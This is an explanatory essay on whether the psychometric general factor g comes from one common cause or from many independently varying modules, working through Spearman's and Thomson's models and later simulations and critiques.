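# Is general intelligence one thing? How a general factor can arise from many independent modules in brains and software

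## What the general factor is and what is in dispute

People who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better than average on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and the general factor of intelligence, or *g*, is the single dimension that best summarizes it statistically. Similarly, AI models that score higher on one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for grading models, tend to score higher on others. Hardly anyone disputes the pattern, but researchers have argued for more than a century about where it comes from, and in particular whether it requires one thing that differs between individuals or could also arise from many unrelated things. The answer bears on whether there is any single thing to raise in order to raise intelligence, in children or in software.

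### Spearman's school marks

The English psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the pattern to psychology in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), which reported on 123 people: children at a village school in Berkshire, boys at a preparatory school for Harrow, and a mixed group of adults. He collected examination marks and teachers' impressions of who was bright. At the village school, he asked the oldest girl to rank her schoolmates for common sense. He also measured how finely people could distinguish two musical tones, two shades of grey or two weights. For pitch, a boy heard two tones and wrote down which was higher.

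Spearman used correlations to compare the measures. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. To calculate it, we express each person's two scores as distances above or below the average, in units of the standard deviation (the typical spread), multiply the two distances together, and average the products over everyone. The correlation is positive if people who are above average on one measure tend to be above average on the other, and zero if there is no such tendency in either direction.

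Spearman had six measures at the preparatory school: Classics, French, English, mathematics, pitch discrimination and musical ability. All fifteen correlations among them were positive, from 0.40 (pitch with music) to 0.83 (Classics with French). He concluded that different intellectual activities correlate because they all depend, to different degrees, on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Most of the later dispute is about whether there is one such function or a group of them.

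By present standards, the evidence was thin. The main pitch correlations come from only the 22 boys who were taking music lessons. Spearman also adjusted correlations upward because measurement error lowers them, and two of his adjusted values came out at 1.01 and 1.04, above the maximum possible correlation of 1. He averaged them with lower results from a second method and arrived at 1.00. By Spearman's own account, laboratory tests from a long-running programme at Columbia University had correlated with students' course marks at an average of only 0.06.

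Researchers have nonetheless replicated the pattern across many contexts, cultures and populations, according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* (2023). But the correlations are not always positive. *g versus c* (2021), which covers two meta-analyses, cites an archive of hundreds of correlation tables from IQ tests, where low, zero and negative correlations often appear among items that otherwise correlate positively.

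### From correlations to a factor

In factor analysis, a researcher takes a table of correlations and asks how well a few unobserved dimensions, the factors, would reproduce it. With one factor the model is

$$z_i = \lambda_i\, g + e_i,$$

where $z_i$ is a person's standardised score on test $i$, $g$ is the person's standing on the factor, and $e_i$ is whatever is left over and peculiar to that test. The number $\lambda_i$ is the factor loading, which is simply the correlation between the test and the factor. If the leftovers have nothing to do with each other, the correlation between any two tests has to equal the product of their loadings, $\lambda_i \lambda_j$.

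Here are the four school subjects from Spearman's table. The last column comes from a least-squares fit of one factor to the six correlations.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.77 |

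(Spearman, who used a different procedure and corrected for measurement error, got 0.99, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.86.) French and mathematics have loadings of 0.86 and 0.77, whose product is 0.66, and their observed correlation is 0.67. For French and English, the product is 0.70 and the observed correlation is 0.67. Four loadings therefore approximate the six correlations fairly well. The reduction is greater with a bigger battery, since twenty tests have 190 correlations but only twenty loadings.

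Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance (the differences in scores on that test) associated with the factor. This share is about 59% for mathematics and averages 72% across the four subjects. That average is unusually high, probably because four school subjects taught to the same boys are more alike than the tests in a varied battery.

*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) provides a more typical, modern example. It analysed four short touchscreen tests taken by volunteers aged 44 to 81 in a large British health study. The volunteers completed visual patterns, matched symbols to digits against the clock, solved a mix of verbal and number puzzles, and tapped numbers and letters alternately in order (1, A, 2, B and so on). Ignoring sign, which is reversed for the tapping task because a lower time is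 a better score, the tests correlated at between 0.30 and 0.41, and their loadings ran from 0.53 to 0.79. *g* accounted for 40% of the variance. This fell to 32% after correction for age and sex, so some of what the tests had in common was due to age differences. Principal components analysis, a related technique that doesn't separate what tests share from what is specific to each, gave a higher figure of 55%.

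The choice of method therefore accounts for some of the spread in published estimates of the share of variance due to *g*. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) gives 40–60% as typical of intelligence tests. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a critic of *g*, gives a range of a quarter to two-thirds in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), with a third as a common value. By either estimate, much of the variance comes from narrower abilities, single tests and noise. People's rankings on *g* are still fairly stable. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (2021) reports that when a large group takes two different and varied test batteries, the two resulting *g* factors correlate highly.

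### Positive correlations guarantee a general factor

The appearance of a general factor follows from the positive correlations, so it is not a separate discovery. Whenever every correlation in a table is positive, the leading factor has a positive loading for every test, whatever the scores measure.

The argument is shortest for the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the test scores with the largest possible variance, given that the squared weights add up to one. The variance of such a sum is

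$$\sum_i w_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j r_{ij},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on test $i$ and $r_{ij}$ the correlation between tests $i$ and $j$. Suppose all the correlations are positive and someone proposes a set of weights in which some are positive and some negative. Now make the negative ones positive. The squares don't change, none of the terms $w_i w_j r_{ij}$ gets smaller, and those that paired a positive weight with a negative one get larger. The mixed set therefore can't have been the best. In the best set the weights all point the same way, and it follows that every test correlates positively with the sum.

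This still leaves open how much of the variance the factor accounts for. Shalizi used a computer to generate random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, with no underlying cause. Across a thousand tables, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. When he restricted the correlations to between 0 and 0.5, which is closer to real test batteries, the average was 29%. In his first random table, one test had a loading of only 0.28 on the factor. Dropping that test, as a test designer might, raised the factor's share of the variance from 56% to 68%.

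Scores on real tests mostly correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold. The algebra doesn't require this, so the pattern needs explaining. Test designers' habit of discarding tests that don't fit could be part of the explanation, but Spearman also found positive correlations among school subjects, which were not designed as a test battery. A general factor follows mathematically from positive correlations, so finding one adds no evidence about what causes them.

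Spearman's original theory went beyond the algebra, because it implied that different tests would not correlate at all once *g* was taken out. Larger data sets proved this wrong by showing that similar tests still correlate. Most psychologists now use a hierarchy instead. *g Theory* (Gottfredson, 2018) describes the best-known version, which John Carroll derived in 1993 by reanalysing hundreds of earlier studies. Carroll's hierarchy has many narrow abilities at the bottom and eight broad ones above them, such as memory, visual processing and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The broad abilities also correlate with each other, so *g* sits at the top.

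### Differences between people and the workings of a mind

All of this concerns how people differ, which is a separate question from how a mind performs a task. A module is a part of a mind or program that does one job and that only some tasks use. Modules vary independently if knowing how good one of an individual's modules is does not help you predict how good the others are.

Factor analysis detects only what differs between the individuals in a sample. If every test in a battery depends on a part of the mind that works equally well in everyone tested, that part adds the same amount to everyone's score. Adding a constant to a set of scores changes no correlation, so the part does not show up in the factor analysis. Damaging it could still ruin performance on every test, and improving it might raise performance on all of them.

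Something can also explain why people differ without explaining how any of them does the task. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, use chess as their example. Hours of training may account for much of the difference between players, but someone who knew this would still know almost nothing about how people play chess. Likewise, they argue, the fit of a single factor, *g*, to differences in test scores does not imply that the brain has one general intelligence module. Shalizi gives a similar example using a table of ten attributes of car models. The leading factor is roughly the size of the car, which summarizes how the cars differ but is not a component of any of them. It correlates positively with price, weight, horsepower and every other attribute in the table except gas mileage.

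Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of structure directly in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures of cognitive abilities*. They had 101 young adults do nine memory and speed tasks on about a hundred separate days. They then computed the usual correlations between people, as well as correlations within each person across days, which show whether someone who did unusually well at one task on a given day also did unusually well at the others. The general factor was much less prominent within people than between them, and the pattern of correlations differed from one person to the next. The structure found by comparing people therefore can't also serve as a description of how any one of them works. This doesn't show that *g* is unreal, because the things that change in a person from day to day, such as motivation,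 are not the things that differ most between people, such as genes and schooling.

*What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) discusses a position that Borsboom and two colleagues took in 2003, that differences in a factor may cause differences in test scores between people even though the factor causes nothing inside any single person. Weinberger objected that anything that counts as a cause here must also operate within individuals. If Weinberger is right, anyone who calls *g* a cause must explain what it does within a single person.

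### Three claims under one name

"Intelligence is a single factor" can mean several things, and people slide between them.

Calling general intelligence one thing can mean that one number summarises an individual's scores well. This descriptive claim is largely true for human test batteries, although the number leaves half or more of the variance unexplained.

The general factor, *g*, may reflect a single cause of the correlations, some property that differs between individuals and raises or lowers performance on every test. Van der Maas and colleagues contrast thermometers with an economic index. If many mediocre thermometers are put in different places, one factor will summarise their readings because the temperature at each place drives them all. An economic index also summarises many figures in one number, but it doesn't make any company prosper. The mathematics of the summary can't settle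 which of the two *g* resembles, and van der Maas and colleagues observe that a century of research has produced no agreement on where *g* comes from.

It can also mean that improving one place would raise performance on everything. Someone can believe firmly in *g* without accepting this. Gottfredson, for example, says that *g* is "no mere chimera of factor analysis" and cites genes and brains in its support, but she also holds that its basis is spread throughout the brain and that *g* is a property of the brain working as a whole. There could also be a single place to improve without a single cause of the correlations. A part that works equally well in everybody produces no correlations, but it might still be the best thing to upgrade.

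In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepted that a general factor can summarize performance across tasks but denied that it needs a common cause. Tasks use many modules, he argued, so a *g* factor would appear "even with independent module variation", as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson had worked out a century earlier. Hanson also argued that intelligence is only a name for doing many tasks well with many good modules, so "there's no one place to improve it".

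## How independent modules produce a general factor

Spearman had a statistical test for a general factor, and he held that correlations could pass it only if one ability ran through every mental test. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to build a set of correlations that passed Spearman's test with no general factor in it. He developed this counterexample into the sampling model of *g*, in which each mental test draws on many independent modules, and two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same modules. Thomson later called the modules "bonds" and pictured them as very small.

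### Correlation from shared parts

Suppose that a person's score on test $i$ is the sum of the qualities of the modules that the test uses:

$$X_i = \sum_{k \in S_i} m_k,$$

where $S_i$ is the set of modules the test uses and $m_k$ is how good the person's module $k$ is. The modules vary independently from person to person, all with the same variance $\sigma^2$. Variances of independent quantities add up, so if the test uses $n_i$ modules, its scores have variance $n_i\sigma^2$.

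The covariance of two tests is the average product of their distances from the mean, before anyone divides by the standard deviations to get a correlation. Each module that the tests share adds $\sigma^2$ to the covariance. A module that only one of them uses adds nothing, because it is unrelated to everything in the other test. With $n_{ij}$ shared modules the covariance is $n_{ij}\sigma^2$, and dividing by the two standard deviations gives

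$$r_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}}.$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ cancels, so the correlation depends only on the counts. In Thomson's version, each die is a module. He throws twenty dice and adds them up for the first test. For the second, he leaves five of those dice on the table, throws sixteen others, and adds up all twenty-one. Over many repetitions, the two totals correlate at $5/\sqrt{20 \times 21} = 0.24$. The dice don't influence each other, but a high first total makes a high second total more likely because the two totals share five dice.

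### Random overlap looks like one factor

So far the overlap could be anything. Now suppose there are $N$ modules altogether, and test $i$ uses each of them with probability $p_i$, regardless of which ones the other tests use. The expected number of modules in test $i$ is $Np_i$, and tests $i$ and $j$ should share about $Np_ip_j$. Putting these into the formula gives

$$r_{ij} \approx \frac{N p_i p_j}{\sqrt{N p_i \cdot N p_j}} = \sqrt{p_i p_j} = \sqrt{p_i}\,\sqrt{p_j}.$$

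In Spearman's one-factor model, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. The formula here is the same, with $\sqrt{p_i}$ as the loading of test $i$. A mind made of independent modules therefore produces the same correlations as a single general ability would.

It is easy to confuse a test's *g*-loading with the square of that loading, $p_i$, which is the share of the test's variance associated with the factor. Gavan Tredoux (2025), a critic of the model, makes this mistake by calling $p_i$ the *g*-loading.

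Take 1,000 modules and four tests that use each module with probability 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25.

| Test | Modules used | A | B | C | D | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 640 | – | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| B | 490 | 0.56 | – | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| C | 360 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| D | 250 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – | 0.5 |

The correlations in the table are expected values. In any one random draw, the overlaps would differ slightly from those expected, and the correlations would typically differ from the table's by about 0.02. The factor accounts for 44% of the variance (the average of the four probabilities), which would be ordinary for a real intelligence test.

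Spearman checked for a general factor with tetrads, which are sets of four tests. If every correlation is a product of two loadings, then multiplying the A–B correlation by the C–D correlation gives the product of all four loadings. So does A–C times B–D, and so does A–D times B–C. The difference between two such products is a tetrad difference, and it should be zero if one factor explains everything. In the table the three products are 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42, and all of them equal 0.168. (For Spearman's four school subjects they are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47.)

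Hardly any module in this example is general, since only about 28 of the 1,000 appear in all four tests. If ten tests each used a random half of the modules, every pair of tests would correlate at about 0.5, but on average only one module would appear in all ten.

In this model, *g* is the sum of all 1,000 modules. The formula for overlapping tests gives the correlation between test $i$ and this sum as $n_i/\sqrt{n_i N} = \sqrt{p_i}$, which is the test's loading. A test therefore has a high loading if it uses a large fraction of the modules.

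### Thomson's dice and Shalizi's simulations

Spearman argued that a general factor was needed to explain the correlations between tests. If each ability served only a group of tests, he reasoned, tests in the same group would correlate highly and tests in different groups hardly at all, so the columns of the correlation table would look quite different from each other. With a single general factor, each column is a multiple of every other, so the columns correlate perfectly. Spearman therefore took a correlation near 1 between columns as proof of a general factor. Thomson noticed that this holds only if the groups don't overlap. One ability might serve tests a, b and c while another serves c, d and e.

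Thomson designed ten imaginary tests that used 145 dice between them. Of these dice, 109 were each used in only one test. The other 36 were each shared by several tests, but never by more than five. He compared all the correlations between the tests with those from a second design, which did have a general factor (19 dice common to every test). The two sets of correlations differed by 0.016 on average, and Thomson estimated that researchers would have to test more than a thousand children to tell them apart.

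Then he and some of his students threw the dice. They made 36 rounds of 145 throws, one round for each boy in an imaginary class. Spearman's criterion, which should equal 1 when there is a general factor, came out at 1.04, and a stricter version came out at 1.01. The check was coarse, because only four pairs of columns had correlations large enough to qualify under Spearman's own rules. But most of the samples Spearman had relied on were no larger than this imaginary class.

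Spearman objected that Thomson had contrived the arrangement. Thomson agreed that it was "of course not a random arrangement" but answered that the criterion had still failed to detect it. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, because the mathematics left the question open.

Thomson later moved from arranged to random overlap. In his 1919 paper *On the cause of hierarchical order among the correlation coefficients*, he treated Spearman's pattern as a general question in probability, and by 1920 he called it the natural order for correlations whose causes are left to chance. Tredoux recounts that Thomson came to think his own theory was more likely than Spearman's and spent decades on it. He once worked through a mind with twelve bonds, which yields 1,078,110 correlations, and reported that all of them had been calculated. In his 1947 obituary of Spearman,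 he granted that there was probably a general factor of intelligence, but the last edition of his textbook dropped this and similar concessions.

Shalizi repeated the exercise by computer in 2007, with a test battery of realistic size. One factor had accounted for much of the variance in his random tables of correlations, even when he let some correlations be negative (40% on average), but those tables did not have Spearman's pattern. In the first table, the loadings implied a correlation of 0.52 between the first and last tests, but the actual correlation was 0.24. A standard statistical check rejected the idea that one factor was enough.

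His second simulation, a variant of Thomson's model, passed that check easily. It had eleven tests, like an earlier edition of the Wechsler intelligence scale for adults, and a pool of 500 abilities that any test could draw on. For each test, the computer picked a number between 1 and 500 and drew that many abilities from the pool. It then added between 1 and 500 abilities that no other test used. This made 2,766 independent abilities in all. Shalizi gave 1,000 simulated people random values on each ability, summed the ones each test used, and added a little noise.

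A single factor accounted for 48% of the variance, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96. The algebra predicts these loadings well. A test that uses $n_i$ abilities, $s_i$ of them from a shared pool of $M$, should have a loading of $s_i/\sqrt{M n_i}$. This gives 0.95 for Shalizi's first test, which used 478 shared abilities and 28 of its own, and 0.39 for his fifth, which used 229 shared abilities and 473 of its own.

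Those results came from a lucky draw. Across a thousand repetitions, the factor accounted for an average of 29% of the variance. In *G Factor Thoughts*, jordantgh (2023) reran the code and got between 20% and 50%, depending on how much the tests happened to overlap.

Shalizi admits that the *g* produced by purely random overlap is too strong, since real batteries such as the Wechsler fail the one-factor check. Random overlap reproduces Spearman's original theory, including the claim, refuted by later data, that a single common factor explains all the correlations between tests.

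### One module against all of them

Since the total over all modules acts as *g*, we can calculate what an improvement would do. If each of the 1,000 independent modules has a standard deviation of 1, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 31.6.

Raising one module by a full standard deviation, from average to better than about 84% of people, raises the total by 1/31.6, or 0.03 standard deviations. That is about half an IQ point, since a standard deviation on the IQ scale is 15 points. Raising every module by only a tenth of a standard deviation raises the total by 100/31.6, or 3.2 standard deviations, which would be 47 IQ points. Scores on test A in the example would rise by 2.5 standard deviations and scores on test D by 1.6.

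So no single module matters much, but a common input, which improves many modules at once, can matter a great deal. A common input is no more efficient per module, since raising 100 modules by a full standard deviation each would lift the total by the same 3.2. It has an advantage only if a single action can improve many modules with less effort than improving them one by one. Schooling might do this for a child, and more training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) might do it for an AI model.

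The result also depends on how many modules there are. With ten modules instead of 1,000, raising one module by a standard deviation raises the total by 0.32 of the total's standard deviation, the same as raising all ten by a tenth of a standard deviation each.

Hanson argued that because modules vary independently, there is no one place to improve intelligence. This follows for the modules themselves if they are numerous and similar in weight, but not for inputs the modules share. If everyone receives the same amount of a shared input, it adds nothing to the differences between people, so it can still be the best thing to increase even when the modules vary independently.

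If some common input differs between people, the modules are no longer independent, and with so many modules even a tiny departure from independence matters. Suppose the input shifts all of a person's modules up or down together, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Any two modules would then correlate at about 0.001, which is too small for psychologists to detect. But each person's shifts are all in the same direction, so they add up in the total, while the independent differences largely cancel. The common input would account for about half the variance of the total, and the correlation between tests A and B would rise from 0.56 to about 0.7. A sampling theory with thousands of modules and no common cause therefore requires the modules to be almost perfectly independent.

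### When the assumptions fail

In Thomson's model, a module either helps with a test or plays no part in it, but real abilities might sometimes hurt. For example, a habit of double-checking could raise a score in arithmetic and lower it on a speed test. A module that helps on one test and hurts on another lowers the correlation between them, so if this happened often enough, the positive correlations would disappear.

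McFarland (2012), in *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*, tested how consistently each ability must act in one direction across tests to produce positive correlations. He simulated ten tests that all depended on eight independent abilities, with random weights in place of Thomson's ones and zeros. Shifting the average weight further from zero made each ability's direction more consistent. For each setting, he generated 100 correlation tables, each from 2,000 simulated people.

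| Shift in the average weight | Mean correlation | Average lowest correlation in a table | Average highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.53 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | −0.32 | 0.62 |
| 1.2 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| 1.8 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.89 |

When the abilities hurt performance as often as they helped, there was no positive manifold. When they mostly had effects in the same direction, the correlations were typically all positive. The same was true when McFarland ran the simulation with a single ability. The mean correlation was −0.01 with no shift and 0.66 with the largest shift. A common cause therefore needs consistent effects just as much as independent modules do, so assuming them doesn't favour either explanation. A common form of principal components analysis never recovered all eight of McFarland's abilities. At the largest shift, it found just one factor in 90 of the 100 tables.

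The general factor depends more on the assumption of random overlap. For example, the 1,000 modules could be divided into two pools of 500, with four tests that use 400 modules each. The first pool is the home pool for tests A and B, and the second is the home pool for C and D. The correlations between the tests then depend on how many modules each test takes from its home pool.

| Modules from home pool and other pool | Correlation within a pair (A–B, C–D) | Correlation between pairs | Tetrad difference |
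|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 300 and 100 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 200 and 200 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

In the top row the pools are disjoint, which produces two strong factors and no general one. This is the case Spearman had in mind. In the bottom row the overlap is random and a single factor fits perfectly. The middle row, where the overlap is clustered, most resembles real test data, because all the tests correlate positively but similar tests correlate more. A factor analyst would find a general factor and two narrower ones beneath it, much as in Carroll's hierarchy. So clustered overlap can fix the flaw Shalizi found in his own simulation. Thomson allowed that the mind might have several "sub-pools".

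Random overlap was a definite claim, but the repaired model no longer predicts much, because theorists can choose the clusters to fit nearly any table of correlations.

Thomson also gave all his modules equal variance, and the calculation of what one module can do relies on this. If one module varied far more than the rest and most tests used it, it would in effect be a common cause. Thomson's answer, which Tredoux quotes, was that the causal background could always be divided into parts of equal importance. But the parts of a divided large module would rise and fall together, so we can't assume that equal parts are still independent.

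The last assumption is that the modules' contributions to a score add up. Thomson added dice in his own model but said he did not "for one moment suggest" that psychological factors could be added like that. Little changes if contributions multiply, because the logarithm of a product is a sum and the derivation applies to the logarithms. But if a score depends on the weakest module involved, as in bottleneck theories, a single module can matter a great deal.

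Tredoux makes the related point that hard problems have steps that depend on each other, so something must divide up the work and combine the partial results. A model that only adds up independent contributions doesn't include such a coordinator. Nearly every test would use it, so if people differed much in how well theirs worked, it would be a common cause, which the sampling model was meant to do without.

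### Objections from the defenders of *g*

*Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post written in reply to Shalizi, begins with his remark that intelligence tests correlate because people design them to. The post responds with examples of batteries whose designers did not want to measure *g*. All 29 subtests in one of these, the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery, correlated positively, though one correlation was only 0.05. In a study of twins who grew up apart, the twins and many of their relatives took 42 tests from three separate batteries, and all 861 correlations were positive. These results are a good answer to Shalizi's remark, but they aren't evidence against the sampling model, which predicts positive correlations among any tests that share modules.

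In the model, different batteries yield similar *g* factors if each test samples the modules at random. If two separate batteries each have ten tests, and each test uses a random half of the modules, the summed scores on the two batteries would correlate at about 0.91, because each sum is a fairly good estimate of the same total. This contradicts the post's argument that different batteries should yield different *g* factors if *g* only reflected the abilities that a battery happens to use. It also contradicts Shalizi's claim, in a footnote, that the factors from two batteries will agree only "by sheer luck". High agreement between batteries, which psychologists do find, is therefore no evidence against random sampling, though it would count against a version in which each battery draws on its own cluster of modules.

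Three harder objections come from *The g Factor* (1998) by the psychologist Arthur Jensen, which the post quotes. Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete abstract patterns, require almost no knowledge. Yet they have some of the highest *g* loadings and correlate strongly with vocabulary, which one would expect to use quite different parts of the mind. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to need nearly the same parts, but they correlate less with each other than vocabulary does with arranging coloured blocks. Jensen also argued, rightly, that it is circular to use the correlations themselves to infer which tests share more modules. Until someone can count the modules in a test without looking at its correlations, the sampling model can't explain why any particular correlation is high or low.

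Jensen's third objection is that some patients with brain damage lose one ability but keep another that normally correlates with it. If the two abilities correlated because they shared modules, destroying one should damage the other. He compared the brain to two motors running off one battery. Both slow down as the battery runs flat, but breaking one motor doesn't affect the other.

The strength of this argument depends on the size of the correlation. In the earlier example, tests A and B correlate at 0.56, and B does not use about 326 of A's 640 modules. Damage confined to those modules would severely impair A without affecting B. But two tests of equal size that correlate at 0.8 must share 80% of their modules, so damage that spares B can affect at most a fifth of A's modules. Severe and selective losses among highly correlated abilities would therefore be hard to explain with the sampling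 model, unless a few modules were indispensable to one test and not to the other.

Eysenck (1987), in *Thomson's "Bonds" or Spearman's "Energy"*, accepted that test correlations couldn't distinguish the two theories. But he argued that if a test's loading reflects the number of bonds it uses, very simple tasks should have low loadings. He cited a reanalysis of tests for selecting aircrew, in which a simple reaction-time task had an average loading of 0.58, the second highest among the selection tests and higher than reading comprehension or arithmetic reasoning. Eysenck thought this was "fairly decisive" evidence against Thomson's theory.

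But if tests also have modules of their own, a test's loading no longer depends only on the number of bonds it uses. In Shalizi's version, with a shared pool of 500, a reaction-time task that used only 170 shared modules would have a loading of 0.58. A reading test that used 250 shared modules and 250 of its own would have a loading of 0.50, despite using almost three times as many modules in total. Eysenck's ranking of the tests is therefore possible under the sampling model. It is still hard to believe that pressing a button in response to a signal uses a third of the shared pool. It would be easier to believe if the modules were things like alertness or the speed of many small brain circuits, but that would move the theory some way towards Eysenck's own view that *g* is a general property of the brain.

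Tredoux thinks the sampling model is Spearman's own model built from the bottom up. Because any bond can contribute to any test, he considers each bond a piece of general ability, and the bonds together "general intelligence sliced and diced into pieces". He adds that the probabilities $p_i$, not chance, determine the pattern of correlations, and that Thomson assigned one to each test without explaining why some tests require more of the mind than others.

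Tredoux is right on the second point. The derivation shows that one factor will fit whatever the values of $p_i$ are, but not where those values come from. He is half right on the first. The sum of the modules does behave exactly like *g*, and anyone who only wants to rank people could call it general ability without error. Jensen likewise regarded sampling as an alternative model of *g*, not a refutation of it. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* compares *g* with height, which is a sum of the lengths of many bones and still a good measurement.

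Improving a single module, though, raises scores only on the tests that use it, not on every test that could have used it. In the four-test example, the average module contributes to fewer than two of the tests, so it is not a small amount of general ability. If *g* were one property, such as the efficiency of nerve cells everywhere in the brain, raising it slightly would raise every score slightly. The two accounts lead to the same predictions about who will score well but different predictions about what an intervention would do. Thomson gave a similar answer in 1949 to critics who took him to mean only that *g* was composite, saying he meant that its causes were "an inextricable tangle".

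### Why correlations can't decide between the models

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revisited the comparison with modern statistics in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. They concluded that the two models cannot be distinguished statistically, and judged that Thomson's could compete with Spearman's on biological grounds. The derivation shows why correlations can't distinguish them. For any set of loadings between 0 and 1, setting each $p_i$ to the square of the corresponding loading gives the sampling model the same expected correlations as Spearman's. A larger sample of people doesn't help, because it only measures those correlations more precisely.

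A sequel by Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), explained how to fit the sampling model to test scores and estimate each person's mental capacity, which is analogous to *g* but not equivalent to it. The paper also corrected Spearman's apparent belief that Thomson's theory required everyone to have the same number of bonds, which would have left little room for people to differ.

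In his notebook page *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests a way around the impasse that uses more than correlations. If scores depended only on one factor and random noise, people's expected scores on ten tests would lie along a single line in a ten-dimensional space, so anyone's position on one test would fix their position on all the others. With more modules than tests, there is no such restriction. One could in principle test the same people many times, average out the noise, and see whether the results fall on a line.

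If people still scattered off the line after averaging, that would count against a theory in which everything apart from *g* is noise. But Spearman also gave each test its own lasting specific ability, which wouldn't average away, so his theory predicts the same scatter. To tell the models apart, researchers need to find out which parts of the brain different tests share, or change something and see which scores move.

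## Other explanations of the same correlations

The positive manifold could have sources other than Spearman's general ability or Thomson's overlapping modules. Abilities could help each other grow during childhood, or a few processes that keep people focused could limit their scores on many tests at once. Each of these mechanisms produces a general factor, but they imply different effects when one part of the mind gets better or worse.

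### One property behind every score

In the common-cause model, the $g$ in Spearman's equation stands for a single property that varies between people and affects their performance on every test. Raising it by one standard deviation would raise scores by 0.8 standard deviations on a test with a loading of 0.8, and by 0.5 on a test with a loading of 0.5. Improving a narrower ability, such as a memory for words that only verbal tests use, would raise scores only on those tests.

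The correlations might come from a general ability that people use on every test. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, argue that the effects of brain damage contradict this. Some injuries impair verbal ability and spare spatial ability, while others do the reverse. If people used the same ability to define words and to mentally rotate shapes, an injury could not ruin the first skill and leave the second intact. Defenders of *g* can answer that each test also needs narrower abilities, and that the injury destroyed one of those. Kovacs and Conway acknowledge this answer but think the evidence leaves hardly any room for a general ability.

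Alternatively, the property might be a condition that affects how well every part of the brain works. Jensen took this view and denied that *g* was a mental process at all. He compared the brain to two motors running on one battery. One motor can break while the other keeps running, so selective brain damage is no objection to this version of the model. The model does need a plausible candidate for the condition that all parts of the brain share.

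Jensen proposed that the correlations come from differences in mental speed, because a faster thinker can finish more steps before the information in mind fades, whatever the information is about. Eysenck emphasised how efficiently nerve cells transmit signals. But Kovacs and Conway point to evidence that attention explains much of the link between speed and IQ. Someone whose mind wanders during a timed task will look slow even if each mental operation is quick.

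Another candidate is working memory, the system that keeps information available while a person is busy with something else. In a reading span test, for example, people read several sentences and then recall the last word of each. Working memory capacity correlates strongly with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and fluid reasoning is statistically almost indistinguishable from *g*. But working memory capacity may not be one thing either. *What Is IQ?* (Kovacs and Conway, 2019) describes it as the product of several processes. If so, equating it with *g* would still leave unexplained why scores on different working memory tests correlate.

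Researchers have also proposed explaining the correlations by physical properties of the brain, such as its size, its capacity to change with experience, and the condition of its white matter, the fibres that connect distant regions. Kovacs and Conway call white matter a promising candidate but report that it explains only about 10% of the variance in *g*, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.32. Even if the whole association were causal, improving someone's white matter by one standard deviation would raise *g* by 0.32 standard deviations, or about 5 IQ points. White matter would also account for only a tenth of the part of the correlation between any two tests that comes from *g*.

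The psychologist David Geary proposes that the correlations arise from the functioning of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. *Mitochondrial Functioning ≠ General Intelligence* (2020) objects that a general factor can emerge from a network of interacting parts without anything that unifies them. This shows that mitochondria are not needed to explain the correlations, but they could still make a difference, since even a well-connected network might run better on a better energy supply.

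The best case for a common cause doesn't depend on any one of these candidates. A common-cause model explains why tests with as little in common as vocabulary and abstract patterns correlate strongly, which Jensen thought the sampling model could not explain. Gottfredson adds that the broad abilities in Carroll's hierarchy all correlate highly with *g*, so each is basically *g* plus something specific to its domain. She also reports that *g* accounts for most of the power of broad test batteries to predict performance at school or work, and that the genetic influences on *g* account for nearly all the genetic influence on the broad abilities. This predictive power doesn't favour a common cause, because a summary of many separate causes could predict just as well. The genetic finding is more relevant because it concerns where the differences come from.

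Critics reply that a century of searching has not found the property, but *g* may have several causes. If ten unrelated conditions of the brain each explained a tenth of *g*, improving any one would raise every score a little. The failure to find a single cause therefore doesn't show that improvements must be limited to particular abilities.

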